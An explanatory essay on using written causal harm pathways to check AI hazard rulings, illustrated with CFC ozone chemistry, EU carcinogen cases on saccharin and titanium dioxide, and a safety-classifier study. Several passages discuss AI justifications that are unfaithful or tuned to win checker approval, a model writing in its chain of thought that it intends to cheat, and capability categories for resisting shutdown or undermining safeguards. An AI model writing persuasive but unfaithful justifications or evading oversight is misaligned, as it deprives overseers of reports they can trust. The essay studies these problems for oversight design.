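# Written harm pathways as checkable evidence for AI hazard rulings

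## What is a harm pathway, and what would it have to prove?

A harm pathway is a written chain of causal links from a method or a substance to a harm. Chemical classification law requires something similar in certain cases, and OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for AI capabilities where it can identify such a pathway. Writing out harm pathways has also been suggested as a way to check AI systems. A system that judged a piece of research too dangerous to pursue would have to write out how the research leads to the harm, so that people could check the steps.

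Harm pathways are needed because people write prohibitions in terms of the science they have. A list of forbidden work names particular organisms, compounds and techniques. An AI system that helps with research, by reading the literature and proposing or running experiments, may find a method that the list doesn't cover. It then has to rule on whether the method is hazardous, since carrying on amounts to a ruling too, and somebody has to be able to check that ruling.

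The terms of a science can go out of date quickly. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, recalls a 1969 symposium where the atmospheric scientist Dütsch described stratospheric chemistry with 17 reactions among eight substances, all made of hydrogen and oxygen, and said that no other reactions mattered there. A rule drafted that year to protect the ozone layer would not have covered chlorine, which was the main worry five years later.

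### Terms

A hazard ruling is a decision about whether a method, substance or line of research is dangerous enough to restrict. A link is a single causal step in a harm pathway, and each link can be true or false by itself. The checker is the person or model that examines the case for a ruling and accepts or rejects it. The justification is the text that the system submits to the checker. It usually contains a harm pathway and may also include other material, such as precedents.

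A justification differs from a chain of thought, which a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. The justification comes later and is written for a reader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives an example of why observers want to read the chain of thought: a model that writes there that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

Developers shape both kinds of text partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends on whether a checker accepts the justification, training favours texts that checkers accept, whether or not they are true.

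### The ozone layer, link by link

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a useful example because their chemistry is public and harmless to discuss, and scientists tested the pathway over many years. CFCs are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists first made them in 1928 as a coolant for refrigerators, and demand grew by 10 percent a year between 1950 and 1975 as manufacturers put them into aerosol sprays, car air conditioners, solvents and foams. Part of their appeal was that they hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed a pathway to harm that starts with this inertness. It has the following links, numbered here for reference.

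1. CFCs that escape at ground level survive in the lower atmosphere. Sunlight there does not break them up, rain does not dissolve them, and the usual oxidants do not react with them.
2. Moving air carries them up into the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 km that holds most of the ozone.
3. At around 30 km, ultraviolet light of short wavelength breaks the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
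4. The chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, and then ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine atom comes out as it went in and starts again, so a single atom can remove thousands of ozone molecules.
5. At the rate at which industry emits CFCs, this loss is large enough to thin the ozone layer.
6. A thinner layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground.
7. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer.

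In 1974 much of this was calculation. Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005) describes Senate hearings that December at which the chairman said that the theory had little experimental evidence behind it and that perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere.

Sceptics questioned the second link early on. They doubted that CCl₃F, one of the two main CFCs, could reach the stratosphere, because its molecules weigh 4.7 times as much as an average molecule of air. In 1975 two research groups collected air from known heights by sending up balloons with evacuated containers whose valves opened at set pressures. The amounts of CCl₃F agreed closely with the curve that Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before, which was nearly level through the lower atmosphere and then fell to almost nothing by about 35 km. The experiment tested two links, because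 the containers would have come back without CCl₃F if the gas had not risen, and the gas would not have disappeared at the predicted height if it had not broken up.

The first link was harder to test because it is a negative. Chemists could rule out the known ways in which the lower atmosphere removes a gas, but not ways nobody had thought of. Rowland describes the solution, which was to measure how long the gas lasts in the atmosphere, whatever removes it. Industry makes all CFCs, so production records show roughly how much has gone into the air, and samples taken from far north to far south show how much is still there. Any removal process, known or unknown, would appear as a shortfall. Samples from 1971, 1979 and 1987 showed CCl₃F rising by about 100 parts per trillion in each eight-year interval. Longer series put its lifetime at 45 years, compared with Molina and Rowland's estimate of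 40 to 60, and that of CCl₂F₂ at 100 years, compared with their estimate of 75 to 150.

For the fourth link, laboratories measured the reaction rates many times. At 30 km, a free chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. Reacting with methane would take the atom out of the cycle, but even then it usually returns. For the last two links, the Los Angeles Times (1986) gave a rule of thumb that ultraviolet light at the surface increases by about twice the percentage by which ozone falls. It also reported a 1982 prediction by the US National Academy of Sciences of 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for each 1 percent of ozone lost.

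The trouble was with link 5, the amount of ozone lost, because the estimates kept changing while the written chain of causes stayed the same. Molina and Rowland projected an eventual loss of 10 percent or more if emissions stayed at the 1972 level. A report of the National Research Council, the academy's research arm, estimated 7.5 percent in 1976. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a later panel estimated 16.5 percent, half of it within 30 years, while a British government report held that such estimates were of doubtful significance. The academy's estimate then fell to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. At the academy's rate for skin cancer, a 16.5 percent loss would mean 198,000 to 495,000 extra cases, compared with 24,000 to 60,000 for a 2 percent loss.

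The United States made its hazard ruling on CFCs before the number had settled, when the pathway was partly tested. In 1975 a federal task force recommended ending most aerosol uses unless later evidence cleared the chemicals. The CFC industry, worth $8 billion and led by DuPont, wanted to see the research first. According to Lambright, the ban on CFCs in aerosol propellants came in 1978, when the research programme was still young.

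### The route that nobody had written down

In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply every spring. The October average fell from 300 to 320 Dobson units (the standard measure of overhead ozone) in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. Although limited to one region and one season, this loss of more than a third was far larger than an eventual worldwide loss of 2 to 4 percent, and the atmospheric models of the time could not reproduce it even roughly.

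They could not because the 1974 cycle barely works in that place. Its second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, and in the lower stratosphere over the pole, with the sun only just above the horizon, there are very few. The chemistry that does the damage there starts on clouds. In the winter dark the air cools to around −80 °C, cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and on their particles two compounds that normally keep chlorine out of circulation react with each other:

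HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which react with ozone to form ClO. Enough ClO builds up for its molecules to combine in pairs as ClOOCl, which sunlight breaks down into chlorine atoms and O₂. The full cycle turns two molecules of ozone into three of O₂ without involving any free oxygen atoms. The 1974 calculation covered only reactions between gases, as Molina and Rowland acknowledged at the time.

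One of the rival explanations shows that a plausible link can have cause and effect reversed. The Antarctic stratosphere had been colder in spring during the 1980s, so several researchers proposed that cooling had caused the ozone loss. Balloon records going back to 1957 showed that August and September were no colder than before, and that the difference began only in October, when much of the ozone had already gone. Ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so the loss of ozone had made the air warm more slowly.

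The evidence that chlorine was the cause came from expeditions in 1986 and 1987. Instruments at McMurdo, the American base, found an unexpectedly large amount of ClO at the heights where the ozone was vanishing. Then a research aircraft flew from Chile into the polar air. On 23 August 1987 it measured high ClO but almost unchanged ozone, because the sun had been back for only a few days. By 16 September about two-thirds of the ozone at that height was gone, and ozone was low at almost every point where ClO was high.

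So the 1978 ruling was right about the substance, and the pathway behind it was correct but incomplete. Anyone who had used that pathway to predict where the damage would appear, or how fast, would have been badly wrong.

### The arithmetic of links and routes

A route leads to harm only if every one of its links holds. Its probability is therefore a product, in which each factor is the probability of a link given that the earlier links are true:

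P(route) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(Lₙ | L₁, …, Lₙ₋₁)

If each link has a probability of 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, five links give 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and seven links, the number in the ozone list, give about 0.48. A checker can therefore find every step convincing even when the whole route is about as likely as a coin toss. The conditions in the formula matter too. The factor for ultraviolet light breaking up CFCs at 30 km covers only molecules that have already reached that height, so doubts about the ascent belong in the previous factor.

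The result also depends on how many links the pathway is divided into. If someone writes the same mechanism as ten links and keeps 0.9 for each, the product falls to 0.35. To be consistent, a checker who splits a link of 0.9 into two equal parts has to give each part about 0.95. A detailed pathway should not look weaker than a vague one merely because it has more links.

Several routes combine in the opposite direction, because any one of them is enough for the harm. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one works is one minus the probability that all of them fail:

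P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

If a method has three independent routes to harm, each with probability 0.59, the probability that at least one leads to harm is 1 − 0.41³, or about 0.93. If the checker shows that one route is impossible, the probability drops to 1 − 0.41², or about 0.83. The method is therefore still very probably dangerous after the checker has correctly refuted one pathway.

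Independence is a strong assumption, however. In the early 1970s scientists also worried about chlorine from the rockets of the planned Space Shuttle. That route and the CFC route begin differently but share link 4. Suppose link 4 has a probability of 0.9 and the rest of each route has a probability of 0.8. Each route then has a probability of 0.72, and the formula for independent routes gives 0.92 for at least one of them holding. The correct value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or 0.86, because both routes fail if link 4 is false.

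Link 5, "CFCs thin the ozone layer," was true whether the loss was 2 percent or 16.5 percent. A probability attached to a link means little unless the link states a quantity, such as a loss of at least 5 percent at constant emissions.

### Four conditions on a justification

A checker needs a justification to meet four conditions. The justification is legible if the intended checker can follow it, faithful if it reports the considerations that actually produced the ruling, sound if its links are true and together lead to the stated harm, and complete if it omits no route or fact that would change the ruling. Hypothetical rulings on CFCs show how each condition can fail while the other three hold.

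Whether a justification is legible depends on who reads it. Suppose an AI system restricts CFCs and submits the atmospheric model it used, as several thousand lines of code and rate constants. Everything in the submission is true, nothing relevant is missing, and the model did produce the ruling. An official with no training in chemistry still couldn't use it to check the ruling, though a chemist like Rowland might be able to.

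A second system restricts CFCs because the name "chlorofluorocarbon" contains "chlor", as do the names of many restricted compounds in its training examples. It justifies the ruling by writing out the seven links clearly and correctly, and no further fact would change the outcome. The justification lacks only faithfulness, since the system didn't use those links to reach its ruling.

An explanation would fail on soundness if a system restricted CFCs because of the Antarctic ozone hole and attributed the hole to the 1974 cycle. The explanation would be easy to follow, and it would be the system's actual reason for the ruling. But one link would be false, because the polar air lacks the free oxygen atoms that the cycle needs. Replacing that link with the cloud chemistry would not change the ruling, so the explanation omits nothing that would change it.

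The most troubling case is perhaps a clearance. Suppose the rule in 1984 was to restrict anything that would destroy 5 percent of the ozone layer. A system follows the gas reactions, arrives at 2 to 4 percent, and clears CFCs. If that figure is right for those reactions, then the links are true, they lead to the harm as stated, and they are the system's actual basis for its decision. A checker could go over every line and find no mistake, even though the system left out the reactions on clouds. Omitted routes are therefore a separate problem when the checker knows less than the system.

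### Does it matter how the system really decided?

How a harm pathway came to be written matters less than one might expect to the question of whether CFCs are dangerous. By Rowland's account, the project began as a scientific puzzle about what becomes of a new man-made molecule, and the search started with processes near the ground. The air samples that balloons collected in 1975 would have been the same whatever had prompted the hypothesis. A checker who has tested each link in the pathway, and has seen that the links join up, has evidence of danger that does not depend on the writer's motives or the system's workings. Although the second system above reacted to a syllable, the pathway it produced was still a good reason to restrict CFCs.

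Few checkers test every link in a pathway, though. A checker who verifies four links and trusts the other three has to ask how the pathway was written. If the system made its ruling first and then looked for a pathway to support it, it could choose from all the pathways it could generate, and the one that reads best may not be true.

Suppose the syllable-matching system must next rule on the ozone risk from hydrogen chloride escaping at ground level, and then on the risk from nitrous oxide. Rain washes hydrogen chloride out of the air within months, so almost none of it reaches the stratosphere. Nitrous oxide contains no chlorine, but it lasts for about 120 years, and some of it turns into nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, which destroy ozone in a cycle much like chlorine's. A checker who took the seven links for the system's actual reasoning would expect it to clear hydrogen chloride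 of ozone risk and look hard at nitrous oxide, but it would do the opposite. To predict how the system will rule on a method nobody has thought of yet, the checker needs to know what its rulings depend on, and she can't learn that from a true pathway for one substance alone.

### A causal pathway as a condition in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already makes an identifiable route to harm a formal requirement, although for judging the company's own models and not for rulings that the models make. The framework lists the capabilities that OpenAI measures most closely and prepares safeguards for, which it calls Tracked Categories. The three current categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. The first is plausibility, which means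 that someone can "identify a causal pathway" to a severe harm in that field, enabled by frontier AI. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The other criteria are that evaluations can measure the capability, that a threat model exists in which the harm is severe, that the outcome is not already achievable without frontier AI, and that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

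That wording is from version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold to the company's newest model and referred readers to the 2025 update.

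The plausibility criterion requires only that a pathway exist. The pathway need not be split into separate links, given a probability, or written so that outsiders can test it, although an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat models. CFCs would have met the criterion easily in 1974. The Antarctic hole would not have, because before 1985 nobody could have identified the route through the clouds. This gap hardly affected the ruling, because the unknown route began with the same three links as the known one, so a restriction on CFCs cut off both. Such an overlap would not help with a dangerous method that had no recognised route at all.

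OpenAI can place capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria in a second group, the Research Categories, for which it has committed to keep developing threat models and ways of measuring. This group includes a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it.

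## What happened when regulators had to state how a chemical causes harm?

Chemical regulators have worked with written harm pathways for decades, mostly for substances that had already harmed laboratory animals. They don't normally need a pathway to classify a substance as a carcinogen, because tumours in animals are enough. The pathway matters when someone argues that those tumours aren't relevant to humans.

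### How regulators rule on carcinogens

The EU classifies chemicals under its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). A member state sends a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), interested parties comment, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment writes an opinion, and the European Commission turns the result into law. A substance goes into category 1A if human studies establish that it causes cancer, 1B if regulators presume that it does, mostly from animal experiments, and 2 if they only suspect it. Malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species, point to category 1B. The category describes what the substance can do, regardless of how many people are exposed to it.

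None of these criteria covers how the tumours developed, but a company can use the mechanism as a defence. The official guidance, quoted in ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017), lets regulators discount a tumour only if its mode of action is "conclusively determined not to be operative in humans". The company therefore has to explain how the chemical causes tumours in the animal and show that some step in that process does not occur in people.

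The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, cannot restrict anything itself, but many governments consult its lists. Its working groups place agents in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or 3 (not classifiable). They weigh evidence of cancer in people, evidence of cancer in animals and evidence about mechanism. The evidence about mechanism can raise or lower an agent's classification. An agent that clearly causes tumours in animals can go in Group 3 if there is strong evidence that the mechanism does not operate in humans.

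### Saccharin

Saccharin is the best-known substance to have made that move. In the 1970s, rats that ate sodium saccharin as 5 percent or more of their diet developed bladder tumours. Most of them were males whose exposure had begun before or soon after birth. Canada banned the sweetener as a food additive in 1977. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label. IARC later listed saccharin in Group 2B.

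Toxicologists then worked out how saccharin harms the rat bladder. At very high doses of sodium saccharin, a precipitate containing calcium phosphate forms in the rat's urine and injures the bladder lining. The lining grows new cells to repair itself, and prolonged extra cell division gives mutations more chances to arise and persist. Saccharin does not itself react with DNA. Researchers tested this explanation by making the rats' urine more acidic, and found that the precipitate did not form and the bladder lining stayed largely normal. Sodium ascorbate, a salt of vitamin C, had similar effects on the rat bladder at similarly high doses, which suggested that the sweetener's own chemistry mattered little.

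Human urine differs from rat urine in the properties that let the precipitate form, including protein content. IARC therefore concluded in 1999 that the mechanism was not relevant to humans and moved saccharin to Group 3. The United States dropped the warning label the following year.

Clearing saccharin took more evidence than restricting it. The restrictions were based on the tumours in rats, and were lifted some twenty years later on the basis of the pathway. Showing that a step in the pathway does not occur in humans would have proved little if the rats had also been getting tumours by another route. Saccharin does not react with DNA, and this, together with the experiments with acidic urine, made a second route unlikely. Studies of people who used the sweetener had also found no consistent increase in bladder cancer.

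### Titanium dioxide and the overloaded lung

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, plastics, paper, cosmetics and medicines. In May 2016 the French agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it in category 1B, as a presumed carcinogen by inhalation. The proposal drew 514 comments, and the industry unanimously held that titanium dioxide needed no classification.

The case rested on rats that had breathed the dust and developed lung tumours. ECHA's committee set out how the dust likely caused them. Macrophages, the cells that clear debris from the air sacs, swallow the particles. When they have swallowed too many, they slow down and eventually stop moving. Driscoll (2022), in *Lung Particle Overload and Lung Cancer*, calls this failure of clearance "lung particle overload" and gives titanium dioxide and carbon black as the typical causes. The remaining dust keeps the lung inflamed,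 and the inflamed tissue produces reactive oxygen compounds that damage the DNA of nearby cells. Because those cells are also multiplying, some eventually form tumours.

A 1997 experiment tested the link between inflammation and mutation. Researchers washed inflammatory cells out of the lungs of rats exposed to particles and grew them together with rat lung cells. The lung cells then mutated more often. Adding catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, suppressed the increase, so reactive oxygen was apparently causing the extra mutations.

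Two inhalation studies reported tumours. In the older one, by Lee and colleagues (1985), benign lung tumours became more common in rats only at 250 mg of dust per cubic metre of air. At that concentration, the rats' lungs had almost stopped clearing the dust. The committee called this excessive exposure and decided that the study should not determine the classification.

In the remaining study, by Heinrich and colleagues in 1995, female rats breathed nano-sized titanium dioxide at about 10 mg per cubic metre for 18 hours a day, five days a week, over two years. Researchers examined the survivors six months later and found adenocarcinoma, a malignant tumour, in 13 of 100 exposed rats and 1 of 217 controls. France had given the study a low reliability score because it used only females and one dose group, whose exposure concentration varied. The committee thought it reliable enough, provided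 that the rats' lungs had not been overloaded as severely as those in Lee's study.

### The density of a particle

To check this, the committee used a calculation by the toxicologist Morrow, who had proposed that clearance slows markedly when particles fill about 6 percent of the macrophages' volume and almost ceases at about 60 percent. He put the number of macrophages in a rat's lung at roughly 25 million, each with a volume of about 1,000 cubic micrometres, which makes 25 mm³ in all. The share that the dust fills is then

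loading = mass of dust in the lung ÷ (density of the dust × 25 mm³)

Heinrich's rats had about 40 mg of dust in their lungs after two years. Solid titanium dioxide has a density of 4.3 mg per mm³, so 40 mg takes up 9.3 mm³, or 37 percent of the macrophages' volume. The committee rounded this to 40 percent and concluded that clearance had slowed greatly but not stopped. It contrasted the study with Lee's on that basis.

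But particles this small clump together. A clump has gaps, so it is less dense than the solid and takes up more room for the same mass. These figures for 40 mg of dust show how sensitive the result is to that difference. The first density is the committee's, and the other two are illustrations.

| Density (mg per mm³) | Volume of 40 mg | Share of macrophage volume |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 9.3 mm³ | 37% |
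| 2.7 | 14.8 mm³ | 59% |
| 2.0 | 20.0 mm³ | 80% |

If the clumps had a density below about 2.7, Heinrich's study would exceed the limit that the committee had used to set Lee's aside. The opinion itself contained most of what a reader needed to work this out. The committee had listed Morrow's limits for several dusts. For talc, which has a density of 2.7, it gave 41 mg per lung as the point at which clearance stops. In a passage on the size of airborne particles, it had also noted that nano-sized titanium dioxide tends to clump, but it did not connect the two facts.

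### Would the route work in people?

The industry also used the defence that had worked for saccharin. It argued that rats are unusually sensitive to dust, and that human lungs move more of it from the air sacs into the surrounding tissue, the interstitium, where it is less likely to start a tumour. There was evidence for this. In coal miners with low exposure, nearly 70 percent of the dust was in the interstitium, compared with about 20 percent of diesel soot in rats. Mice and hamsters that breathed high concentrations of titanium dioxide did not develop the lung tissue changes that rats did.

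The committee accepted part of the argument. It agreed that the tumours in some of the rats that grow from keratin-filled cysts could be considered unique to the rat. But adenocarcinoma is common in people, and human air sacs still retain a good deal of dust. The committee lacked data on how inflammation in human lungs rises with the amount of dust inhaled. Without this data, which it called the "missing link", it could not compare the two species properly.

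Studies of workers found no consistent excess of lung cancer, but they could easily have missed a small one. The highest average exposure in the European factories was about 0.7 mg per cubic metre. From experiments with similar particles, and on the cautious assumption that people are as sensitive as rats, the committee estimated that exposure to 5 to 25 mg per cubic metre over a working life adds 10 percentage points to the risk of lung cancer. In proportion, 0.7 mg would add 0.3 to 1.4 points, which is hard to detect when 5 to 7 percent of the general population gets lung cancer anyway.

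The committee therefore rejected France's proposed category 1B and chose category 2 by consensus in September 2017. IARC had earlier reached a similar conclusion. It placed titanium dioxide in Group 2B because the animal evidence was sufficient, the human evidence was inadequate, and the mechanistic evidence was not strong enough for Group 2A.

The Commission's regulation applied to powders in which at least 1 percent of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less. It included a short version of the pathway, called Note W. According to the General Court's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the note explained that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to significantly impair lung clearance. It added that this was a description and not a criterion for classification.

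### What the judges could review

Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued. In November 2022 the General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the classification on two grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) sets out both. One ground was that the committee had used the density of separate particles, which is always higher than that of clumps, so the judges found its conclusion about Heinrich's study implausible.

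The judges' other ground for annulling the ruling drew on the committee's account of how the harm arises. CLP allows regulators to classify a substance as carcinogenic only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which the judges took to mean a property the substance has in and of itself. They held that titanium dioxide did not qualify because the tumours depended on the size and quantity of particles and on an overloaded lung. They relied partly on the committee's admission that the toxicity was not intrinsic "in a classical sense".

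Legal scholars disagreed about whether judges should go this far. Weimer and Morvillo, in *Out of balance*, argued that the General Court had overstepped the limited review that courts give to technical decisions. France and the Commission appealed, and in February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice but does not bind it, sided with them. According to Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, she thought the judges had annulled the classification because they disagreed with how the authorities had assessed the relevant factors, not because the authorities had overlooked any. She also favored reading "intrinsic properties" broadly.

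Ćapeta conceded that the committee had not clearly explained its choice of density. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), a lawyer's commentary sympathetic to the industry, quotes Ćapeta's view that "an insufficient explanation" does not prove that the committee ignored something. Ćapeta would still have allowed an annulment if the Commission's choice had been scientifically impossible. Kila objects that companies could hardly ever prove that.

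On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice agreed with Ćapeta that judges may not decide which density is right, because that takes a scientific assessment. They may check whether the authority considered every relevant factor, and the authority must be able to show that it did. The committee could not, because its opinion did not explain how it had taken clumping into account when it chose the standard density. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) therefore describes the lower court as having exceeded its powers but reached the right result.

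The error the Court confirmed was an omission. The Court did not find that the clumps had a particular density, that the rats in Heinrich's study were too overloaded for the results to be used, or that titanium dioxide is safe. It also left open what "intrinsic property" means, because the lower court had addressed that question only for completeness.

Reviewing an omission is harder to separate from reviewing the science than the judgment suggests. A judge who calls clumping a relevant factor must already accept that clumps take up more space and that the space matters. Bailleux argues that the Court's distinctions show it is reluctant to review manifest scientific errors openly. Even so, confirming that an opinion never addresses a factor is much easier than choosing a density, and people without training in toxicology did it here.

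### Where the law requires a pathway

In 2023, the EU added hazard classes to CLP, its chemical classification regulation, for endocrine disruptors, which are substances that cause harm by interfering with hormones. To classify a substance this way, regulators must have evidence that it acts on the hormone system, evidence of an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring, and a "biologically plausible link" between the two. For cancer, regulators can classify a substance first and discuss the mechanism later. Category 1 covers known and presumed endocrine disruptors, and category 2 covers suspected ones, for which the evidence is less convincing.

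The fungicide vinclozolin, for example, breaks down into products that block the receptor through which male sex hormones act, and male rats exposed to it in the womb are born with malformed genitals. Those hormones direct the development of the male genitals, so the link is plausible even if nobody has measured every step. The malformations would not have counted towards this class if they had been only a by-product of general poisoning.

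This standard is much lower than proof of a full pathway. The link has to fit what biologists already know, which is easier to show for familiar hormones than for an effect that nobody understands yet. A substance that deforms the offspring of rats by an unknown mechanism cannot enter the class. Regulators can still classify it as toxic to reproduction, under criteria that do not require a mechanism, which limits the harm that can result when the pathway is missing.

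### Skin allergy, one test per link

Toxicologists have also built pathways, called adverse outcome pathways, that are not specific to any one chemical. Each starts with a "molecular initiating event", the first contact between a chemical and the body's molecules, and continues through measurable "key events" to the harm. Any chemical that triggers the first event strongly enough should set off the rest.

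The standard example is skin sensitisation, in which people become allergic to something that touches their skin. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes internationally accepted test methods, described its pathway in 2012. First, the chemical binds to proteins in the skin. Skin cells called keratinocytes respond with inflammatory signals. Dendritic cells, which carry samples of foreign material to the immune system, become active and travel to the lymph nodes. There, T cells that recognise the altered protein multiply, and the next contact with the chemical can cause a rash.

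Laboratories can test the first three of these events without animals, by mixing the chemical with short protein fragments and by exposing cultured cells of the two kinds to it. An OECD guideline from 2021 includes a simple rule for combining the results. The laboratory runs two of the tests, accepts the answer if they agree, and uses the third to break a tie. If each test is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. Combining several imperfect tests along one pathway can therefore give a more reliable answer than a single test, although a chemical that dissolves poorly may cause errors in all of them at once.

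The pathway covers only chemicals that form covalent bonds with proteins. Nickel, one of the most common causes of contact allergy, binds to proteins differently, so the OECD's guideline for the protein test excludes metal compounds. A negative result would not show whether nickel is safe. The toxicologists knew about this limit and wrote it down, whereas the chemists who calculated ozone loss in the early 1980s could not have noted that their calculations omitted the effect of clouds over Antarctica, because they did not yet know about it.

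### Does asking for a mechanism delay protection?

The consumer group foodwatch called the 2025 judgment a setback for public health. It finds the reasoning contradictory because the Court held that the lower judges had gone too far, yet upheld their ruling. It expects companies to challenge more classifications as a result. It also accuses the industry of refusing for years to give ECHA adequate data on nano-sized titanium dioxide. If that is true, companies benefited from a gap in the evidence that they had helped to create.

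The worry about lawsuits seems justified. Opponents can attack every number in a published pathway, and one weak number was enough to overturn a classification that had taken years to produce. Writing less to avoid being sued is also risky, because under the Court's rule a factor that an authority leaves out of its opinion counts as one it may not have considered. Leaving out overload would not have protected the committee either, since the industry had raised it during the consultation.

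The evidence that stating a mechanism delays regulation is more mixed. ECHA's committee published its opinion 16 months after receiving the proposal, and that time included all the work on mechanism. The Commission then took more than two years to publish its regulation, and companies had until 1 October 2021 to comply, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*. Most of the wait therefore came after the scientific opinion. With saccharin, the restrictions were in place long before anyone understood how the tumours arose.

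Delay is a more serious danger where the law requires regulators to establish the pathway before acting, as it does for endocrine disruptors, and where no other hazard class covers the substance. CLP's approach to cancer is probably better. Regulators may act on observed harm and must consider arguments based on mechanism, but whoever wants the harm disregarded must prove the argument. A mistake in the committee's own use of mechanism can still cause the classification to be overturned, as it did here. A modest remedy would have been to add a paragraph explaining the choice of density, or a second calculation with a lower density. The second calculation is worth requiring because it might have weakened the case for classification.

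### What carries over to AI rulings

In the density dispute, outsiders could find the faulty step because the committee had printed the formula, the mass of dust and the density. If the committee had written only that "the exposure was not excessive", the companies would have had much less to test. A justification from an AI system should likewise give the quantities its ruling depends on and show how far each could change before the ruling changed.

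However, the Court's test needs adjusting for such a system. A human committee that has to show it considered clumping will usually have to discuss it. An AI system can easily add a sentence about clumping to any justification, and if developers train it on whether checkers accept its texts, it may learn to do so even when clumping had no influence on the ruling. The recalculated result is better evidence than such a sentence, because a checker can redo the arithmetic.

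Regulators also had opponents with money and expertise. The companies that sued over titanium dioxide had good reason to check the overload calculation line by line. Researchers may object in the same way when an AI system restricts work they wanted to pursue, but the people put at risk by research it clears may never hear about the ruling. A wrong clearance is therefore likely to meet less resistance than a wrong restriction, and someone would have to deliberately take on the job of challenging clearances.

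It is harder to give an AI system the time and experiments that were available in the chemical cases. Toxicologists had two decades to test the saccharin pathway, which they did by changing the acidity of rats' urine. The dispute over titanium dioxide lasted more than nine years from proposal to final judgment. An AI system partway through a research project needs an answer much sooner, and the obvious experiment may be the one it is deciding whether to allow.

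The largest difference between the two kinds of ruling is that regulators had evidence of tumours before they argued about mechanism, and could have restricted both substances without any pathway. When an AI system encounters an unforeseen method, there is no record of harm, so a restriction has to be based on the pathway itself. One way to reduce the work of checking it might be to reuse established links, as toxicologists do with adverse outcome pathways. If a new chemical binds to skin proteins, they don't have to establish again that activated T cells lead to a rash. A pathway for a new method could similarly join an established one, and the checker would then need to examine only the links before the join.

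## How do AI classifiers write out routes to harm, and how accurate are they?

Safety classifiers are the AI systems that come closest to making hazard rulings today. A company runs one alongside a chatbot to judge whether a user's request or the chatbot's reply is harmful. Most classifiers return only a label, which leaves anyone who disagrees with little to argue against, but some also write reasons. Researchers usually test these systems by counting how often their labels match those in public collections of requests. They check less often whether the reasons are true.

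### A tree of consequences

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that must list consequences before it assigns a label. The analysis assumes that a chatbot has answered the request helpfully. A language model then lists the stakeholders, which are the people or institutions the answer might affect. For each stakeholder it lists actions that might do harm, and for each action the harmful effects. It rates each effect's likelihood (low for under 30 percent, medium for 30 to 70 percent, high for more) and extent (minor, significant, substantial or major), and marks the effect as immediate or later. The model then does the same for benefits. Li and colleagues call the result a harm-benefit tree.

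Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote trees for 18,901 requests. The trees contain 18.5 million features, which are single entries such as a stakeholder or a likelihood. Li and colleagues used the trees to train two small models, one to write the harms and one to write the benefits.

For a harmful request, the small models' trees list 15 stakeholders on average, with 3.9 harmful actions per stakeholder and 3.6 effects per action. Multiplying these averages gives about 210 harmful effects, and the same calculation gives about 205 benefits. Each entry is easy to read, but few people would check 400 of them to review one decision.

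A branch of the tree also contains much less detail than the harm pathway for CFCs did. It goes from the chatbot's answer to a type of action and then to an effect, without the mechanism that connects them. A tree about CFCs could list skin cancer as an effect, but it would have no place for the gas rising into the stratosphere or for the chlorine cycle, which are the links that scientists could test. A checker can therefore do little more than judge whether a branch is plausible.

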